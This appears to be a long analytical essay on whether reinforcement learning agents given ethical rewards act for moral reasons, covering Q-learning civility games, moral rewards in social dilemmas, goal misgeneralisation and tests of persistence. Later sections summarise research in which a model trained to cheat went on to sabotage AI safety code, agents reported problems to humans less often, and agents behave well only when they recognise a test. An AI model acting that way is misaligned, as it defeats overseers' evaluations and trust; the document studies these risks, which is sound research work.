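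After ethical embedding, the Q-learner stores one merged estimate per action, which doesn't show that ethics took priority. For example, the total of 2.29 for using the bin could equally come from a policy that earned 2.29 on its task and nothing for ethics, or from one that earned 9.39 on its task and hit someone on the first tick.

The priority of ethics lies in the designer's algorithm, which fixes the weight before the agent starts learning.

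The lexicographic learner of Skalse and colleagues checks a separate ethical table first at every decision, so the priority of ethics is part of how it chooses.

Having two tables doesn't make this difference by itself. Let $Q$ be the merged estimate, and let $Q_0$ and $Q_e$ be the individual and ethical returns that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy that is best for the total. Because returns add up:

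$$Q(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) + w_e\,Q_e(s,a)$$

A designer could store $Q_0$ and $Q_e$ separately and have the agent combine them at each decision. This agent would behave exactly like the merged agent, so any moral difference must come from the rule for using the tables.

The lexicographic rule has some advantages here besides being unaffected by the scale of the individual rewards. A designer can have the agent skip the individual table for certain decisions and break ties by tossing a coin, which would genuinely exclude individual rewards from those decisions. An observer can also see whether the agent chose an action on ethical grounds or only to break a tie.

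But the designer also wrote the ranking. In the gathering game, some agents ranked their individual objective first, and they differed from the ethics-first agents only in the order of the two objectives. Nothing in the program would make an agent object if someone reversed that order.

The ethical table also contains the same kind of information as the merged one. If hitting someone carries a penalty of 1, the table records an expected loss and nothing about pain or injury. Keeping ethical values separate builds the priority of ethics into the agent as well as its environment. This brings the agent closer to lasting conformity without making it more responsive to the reasons behind the norm. The merged and lexicographic agents would behave identically in an unchanged civility game.

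### Where moral terms apply in a learning system

Knoks and Slavkovik try to make such judgements more precise with ideas from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other norms have in common. They distinguish four main groups of normative terms and consider which parts of a learning system each can describe:

| Group | Examples | What it can describe |
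|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, forbidden | actions, policies |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better, worse | actions, policies, rewards |
| Fittingness | appropriate, justified | actions, policies |
| Reasons | a reason for, a reason against | rewards |

Within a domain such as morality or self-interest, they call an action good if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the optimal policy. An action can therefore be bad in itself but right as part of a longer plan. In the civility game, every step towards the goal has an individual reward of −1, but those steps are right in terms of self-interest.

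An ethical reward of −1 marks an act as bad but not as forbidden, because rewards come in degrees and being forbidden doesn't. An act can also be wrong without being bad. Pushing the rubbish aside harmlessly has an ethical reward of 0, so it is neutral, but if the agent could have used the bin, the push is wrong in the sense that it isn't part of the optimal policy for the ethical reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating rewards as reasons. First, there are usually several reasons for and against an action, but an ordinary reward is a single number. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and we can't always add them up. For example, going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy, and a single reward for the run doesn't show either fact. Using several rewards eases this problem.

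They also distinguish overall judgements from the reasons that contribute to them. If you break a promise to a friend to save a child, you do the right thing overall, but the promise still counts, which explains why you owe your friend an apology. They favour systems that can explain an overall judgement by the reasons behind it. A merged value can't do this by itself, though two tables could at least show that an action was ethically better but slower.

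The fittingness terms are the most relevant to Kant's shopkeeper. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. This person acts for the right reason, unlike someone who makes the same donation to look good or because most doctors have brown eyes.

In this application of fittingness to reinforcement learning, a choice is fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy. A vain donor and a sincere one who give in all the same situations follow the same policy, so their choices are equally fitting despite their different motives.

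To tell whether a learner acts for moral reasons, we need to know what its choices depend on. The state in the civility game includes the other agent's position, and changing that position can change what the learner does. In this limited sense, the learner responds to the presence of someone it could hurt. But Q-learning with a table estimates the value of each action in each state separately. If the learner has never found rubbish in a particular corner, its estimates for that corner still have their starting values, even if it has learned elsewhere not to hit anyone. A person who avoids throwing things at people because it hurts them doesn't have to relearn this in each new place.

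An agent that stores the relevant fact can do better. For example, the reason-based agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applies the rule about people in the water wherever it detects someone there.

Responding to moral reasons may not require the concept of morality. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is doing wrong. In Arpaly's view, Huck deserves moral credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. On this view, an artificial agent could act for moral reasons without knowing that one of its rewards was called "ethical", but its choices would have to depend, in the right way, on what happens to people.

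### The "Cake or Death" problem

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, argues that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an idealised ethical agent. One of its examples is a deliberately absurd dilemma called "Cake or Death". The agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can bake, kill or ask a companion which of the two is ethical. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical.

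Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely and that everything else earns 0. The expected rewards are then:

| Policy | No discounting | Discount factor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Asking first is the best policy when future rewards are not discounted. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman take this as evidence that a reinforcement learner can find the sensible thing to do.

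Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate ethical utility function because it provides a standard for calling an action moral. But they object that the example makes killing three people the morally best act in one of the two cases. They also describe the learned policy as incidentally moral. The agent asks because asking has the highest expected reward, which in their view has little to do with whether the policy is morally right.

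The last column of the table supports them. With the discount factor from the civility game, killing at once has a higher expected reward than asking, because the agent has to wait a step for the answer. Asking is the best policy only if the discount factor is above 0.75. Whether the agent checks before killing three people therefore depends on how much it discounts future rewards, a setting unrelated to killing.

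Conscientious people also ask when they are unsure what is right, but they don't regard killing three people as something they would do if a companion approved. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of others, and that someone who cared only about doing whatever turned out to be right would have a moral fetish. The agent in "Cake or Death" resembles that person because its choice depends on which act the companion labels ethical, not on anything about the three people.

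The conclusion that an agent is only incidentally moral applies less clearly to ethical embedding, because the designer deliberately matches the reward to ethics. But the learner still selects the policy for its total reward.

### Moral agency without a mind

One reply to all this is that the agent's reasons don't matter. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. They define an agent by three abilities:

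- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes

Whether something has these abilities depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Morality is then a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Under this definition, animals and organisations can also be moral agents.

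This definition suits the civility game well, because the threshold could be that the agent never receives a penalty for breaking a norm. A policy that never hits anyone would then be good, whatever produced it. But a learner that hit someone once while trying a random action during training would count as evil, even if it never did so again.

The usual view ties moral agency to accountability. As *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* explains it, anyone subject to moral standards is answerable for meeting them. Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from accountability, so they can call a program's conduct evil without blaming the program.

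*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that whether an agent counts as a moral agent depends on who is looking. A user may see an agent that acts on its own, while its designer sees a table that determines everything it does. If the table can't change, the paper argues, the designer's view shows that the agent isn't a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A Q-learner fits this description once its designer ends its training. Its table is then fixed, so from the designer's view it has lost the adaptability that Floridi and Sanders require of a moral agent.

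Knoks and Slavkovik treat Floridi and Sanders' definition as a stipulation. They find it useful because even very simple agents can help or harm people, which gives us reason to assess what those agents do. The definition is enough for someone who wants to know whether a delivery robot is safe to have around. But meeting it doesn't show that the robot acts for moral reasons, because the definition deliberately leaves reasons out.

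### If reward is not what the agent wants

The comparison with Kant's shopkeeper assumes that the agent seeks reward as the shopkeeper seeks profit. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, a claim taken up in *Two notions of a goal*. On his view, the training algorithm uses reward to change the agent, but the agent need not pursue it.

Suppose a robot with a neural network receives a reward each time it puts litter in a bin. After each reward, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. These computations need not include any thought about reward. If the robot later had to choose between binning litter without a reward and getting the reward without binning litter, it might well bin the litter.

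Training selects for behaviour that earns reward, and just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If all the litter in training is red, a robot that collects red objects earns as much reward as one that collects litter, so the rewards don't determine which of the two goals the robot has learned.

*Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between optimising an agent and optimising its actions. Training changes the agent so that it does better by some measure. The agent chooses actions that lead to the states it aims for. Once training stops, only the second process continues.

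If this argument is right, the charge of selfishness is much weaker, because an agent that doesn't pursue reward isn't being civil for the sake of reward. But the claim of internalisation is weaker too, because an ethical reward wouldn't automatically become the agent's goal either. An agent that earned the highest ethical reward in training might have learned to care about litter, bins or red objects, so its high score wouldn't show that it had learned to care about people.

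The argument is strongest for methods that adjust a neural network's behaviour directly, without learning a model of the world. It is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek them. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

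Tabular Q-learning, which the Barcelona group uses, is one of the hardest cases for the argument because the agent normally picks whichever action has the highest estimate of future reward. The comparison with the shopkeeper therefore holds up fairly well during training, but not afterwards. If the designer freezes the table and switches off the ethical reward, the agent keeps using the bin, whereas the shopkeeper would start cheating once he noticed that honesty was no longer profitable. The agent is more constant only because its estimates are fixed and it can't learn that the reward has gone.

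### People also learn from reward and punishment

Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for hitting, yet many of those children grow into adults who share and don't hit for moral reasons. *Two notions of a goal* observes that people are born with very few aims and learn most of them from feedback. If learning from reward ruled out acting for moral reasons, hardly anyone would act for them. Aristotle went further and held that people become just by doing just acts, and that virtuous people come to take pleasure in them. Whether an agent acts for moral reasons therefore depends on what its training produced, not just on the fact that it was trained with rewards.

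Children, however, are usually given explanations as well as rewards and penalties. In a 1967 study of American seventh-graders, the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared styles of discipline. In middle-class families, children whose mothers explained how a misdeed affected other people tended to score higher on measures of moral development, while those whose mothers relied on force and threats tended to score lower. These were correlations, and some children may be easier to reason with. Still, they fit the idea that an explanation can teach something that a penalty alone does not.

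An explanation such as "you hurt her" names a feature of the act that a child can recognise in new situations. The child also sees the other person cry and knows what pain is like. The learner in the civility game receives only −1 and a new arrangement of positions on a grid. Larger agents could receive much richer information, including explanations in words, so this is a limit of the current method rather than of all machines.

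Children can also come to disagree with the people who raised them. A child whose parents punish her for befriending a neighbour of another religion may keep quiet about the friendship and later conclude that her parents were wrong. She can do this because she has other grounds for judging the friendship, including what she knows about the neighbour. The Q-learner, by contrast, would learn to stop using the bin if someone changed the civility reward during training so that using the bin earned −1.

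## Whether ethical behaviour lasts when rewards and situations change

One sense of "internalise" was to conform lastingly, and a learner that stops using the bin as soon as someone reverses its reward doesn't do that. Researchers can test for lasting conformity by training an agent with an ethical reward, then changing its partner, the stakes or the setting, or stopping the reward, and watching what it does.

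### What a test of persistence can show

The meaning of the result depends on whether the agent is still learning:

| Change | The policy is frozen | The agent keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| New partner, stakes or setting, same ethical reward | Shows which features of its training the policy depends on | Shows whether the ethical reward still wins under the new conditions |
| No more ethical reward, same situation | Shows nothing, because the agent can't react | Shows how fast the behaviour fades and whether anything else supports it |

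An agent that keeps learning can, for uninteresting reasons, continue to behave well after the ethical reward is removed. Suppose the designer of the one-learner civility game removes that reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the three policies as three options and assume the agent slightly corrects its estimate of an option's value each time it uses that option. At a weight of 7.1, the estimates start at 2.29 for using the bin, 2.28 for only following the norm and 1.12 for shoving. Without the ethical reward, the true values are 0.59, 1.43 and 4.67.

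An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate soon stops using the bin and settles on the norm-abiding policy, whose estimate falls to about 1.43 and stays there. That is still above its outdated estimate of 1.12 for shoving, so the agent never discovers that the penalty has gone. An agent that occasionally tries a random action finds this out and starts shoving.

The test also needs a comparison agent that never had an ethical reward. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained on the individual reward alone still hurt nobody in 37% of episodes, so some good conduct occurs without ethical training. An agent may also fail in a new setting only because it can't navigate there. Designers face a related problem when they reuse a reward instead of a policy. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found in *ME* that how well hand-set ethical rewards work depends heavily on the environment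 and the chosen numbers.

### Moral rewards in three social dilemmas

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave Q-learning agents rewards based on moral theories. Two agents repeatedly chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, in one of three games:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (cooperator, defector) | Both defect |
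|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

A selfish agent received these payoffs as its reward. For the moral agents, a moral reward replaced the payoffs altogether, so there was no individual reward to outweigh:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
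| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue (equality) | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating |

A fifth moral agent gave equal weight to equality and kindness, and behaved almost exactly like the kind agent. Each agent saw only the two moves of the previous round. Every pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times.

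In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents never defected, so they cooperated with one another and the selfish agent exploited them in every run. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish or equality agent exploited these four agents in 56% to 57% of runs. The equality agent was less cooperative than they were in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, exploiting other moral agents in 15% to 20% of runs, though it slowly became cooperative with longer training.

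The deontological agent always cooperates with a selfish partner, although its norm doesn't require it. Once the partner has defected, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, and neither choice leads to later losses if the agent behaves well afterwards. Since all estimates start at zero, the two actions tie exactly. The agent's cooperation probably comes from how the program breaks ties rather than from the moral reward.

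Some of the selfish agent's good behaviour is equally accidental. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, more than 40% of its runs with these moral agents ended in mutual cooperation because it hadn't finished learning. Defecting against a partner that always cooperates would have earned it 5 instead of 4.

A utilitarian agent and one that cooperates out of habit would also act the same way in these games, because cooperating raises the total payoff in all three whatever the partner does. Each pair of agents learned from scratch, so no agent that had learned with a kind partner later met a selfish one. The experiment therefore shows what agents with moral rewards learn with different partners, but not whether their behaviour lasts when the partner changes.

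### From one game to others

The same team came closer to testing whether ethical behaviour lasts in a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave the model a table of payoffs without naming the game, and they called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that it couldn't just repeat what it had read about the dilemma.

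The model's main opponent was tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The model trained for 1,000 episodes under one of several rewards: its own payoff, the utilitarian sum of both players' payoffs, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, or its own payoff plus that penalty. Each experiment used five random seeds.

The model learned to defect when its reward was its own payoff and to cooperate when the reward was utilitarian. With the deontological penalty, it almost never defected against a cooperator. With the combined reward, it cooperated and defected about equally often but also learned not to defect against a cooperator.

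In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward. Cooperation rose during training, but not as high as in models given a moral reward from the start. In later tests, the two groups played much alike. This is encouraging for repairing selfish models, but it also suggests that 500 episodes are enough to overwrite what a model learned before. The main experiments switched only from selfish to moral rewards, so they did not test how well a moral policy resists later selfish training.

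In the transfer tests, the frozen models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games against a random opponent, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". The tests measured moral regret, the gap between the moral reward a model could have earned and what it did earn.

The deontological models had very little regret in any of the games. They mostly defected after the opponent had defected and almost never after it had cooperated. This fits the norm against defecting against a cooperator, but a model that had only learned tit-for-tat from its training opponent would also fit it, because tit-for-tat defects only after the other player has defected.

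The utilitarian models almost always cooperated, whatever the opponent had done and whatever the payoffs were. In one of the new games, the best joint result requires defection, so by continuing to cooperate they did badly by the utilitarian standard that the reward was meant to teach. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on a game where cooperation is best had biased the models towards cooperation itself.

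Two further checks showed that the learning was closely tied to the wording. When the researchers kept the labels from training but swapped their meanings, the models couldn't reverse what they had learned about each label, so their behaviour changed. And when prompts offered the old labels without payoffs, the models often chose between them much as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model has generalised a moral framework. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

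*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to settings less similar to the training tasks. In its experiments, fine-tuning a language model only on number games with moral rewards, with no moral language in the prompts, reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings by up to 35%. The benefit appeared only after training on public goods games, not after two-player reciprocity games, and only if the difficulty of the games matched the model's ability.

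In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pool, which grows and is then divided equally. The game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has ten players and triples every contribution. A player who alone gives one token gets back only 0.3, but if everyone gives one, each gets back 3. Perhaps a group game like this rewards concern for people in general, while a two-player game can reward merely reciprocating the other player's moves. That would explain why only the group game's training transferred, though the 35% is the largest reduction, not an average.

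### Learning a goal that only looked right

The utilitarian models are an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward had always been for collecting the coin, but running to the end had earned the same reward in training.

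An ethical reward can fail in the same way, as with the robot that saw only red litter in training and might have learned to collect red objects rather than litter.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents learn from training. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 trained on a single object. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, with no further reward for the first. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all possible pairs of 24 objects (276 pairs), including some objects with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

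The agents behaved fairly consistently. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. Shape mattered more than colour. Agents also kept valuing features of their first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object didn't share them.

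Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent has internalised ethics. Goals with no moral content can also outlast their rewards, as when an agent still heads for diamonds after millions of steps of training on crosses.

The order of training also mattered. When the second object shared a feature with the first, agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features. If this carries over to ethical training, a robot that already collects red objects might learn little about litter from a training stage where all the litter is red. Brown and Young chose a toy setting, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to larger systems.

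### Behaviour that spreads in large language models

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of attempts.

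After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) found that the effects of narrow fine-tuning on antisocial traits spread in a similar way. In dilemmas where the harmful act is wrong by both utilitarian and deontological principles, the fine-tuned models endorsed it 44.3% of the time on average, compared with 22.3% for the original models. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the results show a change in stated judgement rather than in conduct.

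Good behaviour might spread in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) sets up experiments to test this, using models trained on consequentialist, deontological or virtue-based principles.

Further training can also weaken one part of ethical conduct and leave another intact. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists who shared one reward for the group's results. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report.

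But the agents became less likely to tell humans when something was wrong. Reporting declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, while in a whistleblowing scenario it fell and then recovered. A test that counted only harmful acts would have missed this change. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because nothing in the training rewarded reporting to outsiders, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

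In their review, Tennant and colleagues say that trained ethics might be fragile because fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around a model whose core stays the same. Further training could then easily remove the wrapper. They also cite the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that ethical reasoning would be harder to remove if the system had learned it from the start, together with its other skills.

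These findings apply only indirectly to agents like those in Barcelona. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model that cheating was acceptable changed which behaviour spread to other situations, even though the model still earned its reward by cheating. The model had already been trained on a great deal of text about cheating and sabotage, so it could interpret the same act differently depending on what it was told. A Q-table has no such background. Identical sequences of states, actions and rewards always produce an identical table, and no explanation from the designer can alter it. A Q-table also can't extend the behaviour it has learned, ethical or not, to unfamiliar states.

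The results are more relevant to an agent that combines an explicit ethical reward with a language model, as in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. Such an agent might extend a norm, or a mistake, to cases that its designer never listed. If it learns to earn praise by hurting people and then helping them, and this works like cheating on programming tasks, it may start to misbehave in other ways too. But the Anthropic team rewarded cheating, and the antisocial fine-tuning had no ethical reward either, so neither study measures how the effects of an explicit ethical reward would spread.

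### Ethics as a stable disposition

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge ethical agents by whether their traits persist. In their view, rule-based systems cope badly with ambiguity and change, and a single reward hides conflicts between values. Drawing on virtue ethics, which puts character first, they define ethics as dispositions in the agent's policy, meaning fairly stable habits that survive changes in incentives, partners or context. Researchers would report an agent's traits, how well they last, and the trade-offs between values.

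They name two suitable interventions, the partner swap and the incentive flip, but don't specify a measure or run an experiment. One possible measure compares the ethical agent with an agent that had no ethical training. Let $b$ be the share of episodes in which the ethical agent complies with a norm, and $c$ the share for the comparison agent. The retention is then:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{b_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}}$$

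In the two-agent civility game, the penalty raised the share of episodes without injuries from 37% to 100%, a difference of 63 points. Suppose that with a new partner the share is 40% without the penalty and 80% with it. The difference would then be 40 points, and the retention would be 40/63, or about 63%.

So the proposal can yield a usable test, but the tester still has to decide how large a change to make. A frozen policy that can't perceive incentives passes every incentive flip, but an agent that keeps learning from rewards with a finite ethical weight fails if the flip is large enough, because the weight needed to keep it ethical depends on the environment. Calling a disposition "stable" is therefore uninformative unless we specify which changes it withstands and how large they can be.

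An agent can also behave consistently without behaving ethically. The utilitarian language models cooperated in every game, including the one where cooperating made the joint result worse. A good test has to include situations where the right action changes, and give credit to an agent that changes its behaviour to match.

Ghasemi and Crowley suggest several ways to build lasting dispositions. Agents could learn from imperfect examples of good conduct by other agents or people. Designers could keep values in separate rewards, and draw on traditions such as Confucian or Persian ethics. A further method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, pulls the agent towards a model of virtuous behaviour $\pi_0$:

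$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $L$ the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull. In an earlier experiment based on a game about a border official, agents chose the honest action more often as $\lambda$ increased, under various chances of arrest.

The formula also shows how such a disposition gives way. Take a single choice between honesty and a lie that gains $g$, and let $\pi_0$ always be honest. If $p$ is the probability of honesty, the agent maximises $g(1-p) - \lambda(1-p)^2$, which gives:

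$$p = 1 - \frac{g}{2\lambda} \qquad \text{for } g \le 2\lambda$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the agent lies 10% of the time for a gain of 2, half the time for a gain of 10, and always for a gain of 20. Any gain, however small, produces some lying. The strength of the pull towards virtue is another weight that a designer has to choose to suit the temptations the agent will face.

Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch a system that first blocks forbidden actions and then switches between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one, depending on context. They hypothesise that such a system would keep its dispositions better when partners or incentives change. They ask whether any of these methods can avoid being reduced to a single number, and say this reduction may be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning.

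### When the agent can recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. In the civility game with a camera, for example, shoving whenever the camera was off earned the highest reward.

Suppose that, before any testing, a researcher considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the agent always behaves well, or it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises each test independently with probability $q$, the chance that it always behaves well, given that it has passed $n$ tests, is:

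$$\frac{1}{1 + q^{\,n}}$$

If the agent recognises half of the tests, 20 passes raise the chance that its good behaviour is general from 50% to almost 100%. If it recognises 95% of them, 20 passes raise the chance only to about 74%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 50% however many it passes.

A Q-learner in the civility game can recognise a test only if its state includes a sign of one, such as whether a camera is on. A language model processes the whole prompt and may recognise a test from its wording, since an artificial dilemma with a table of payoffs looks little like ordinary work. Researchers can make tests more like normal use, or deliberately vary the signs of observation. The public goods experiment in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, for example, compares public with anonymous contributions. An agent that gives less when it is anonymous is responding at least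 partly to its audience. Equal contributions are reassuring only if the agent doesn't treat both versions as tests.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. If an agent breaks a norm even when it could have recognised that it was being tested, this shows that its conformity doesn't last, provided that it understood the situation and was able to comply.
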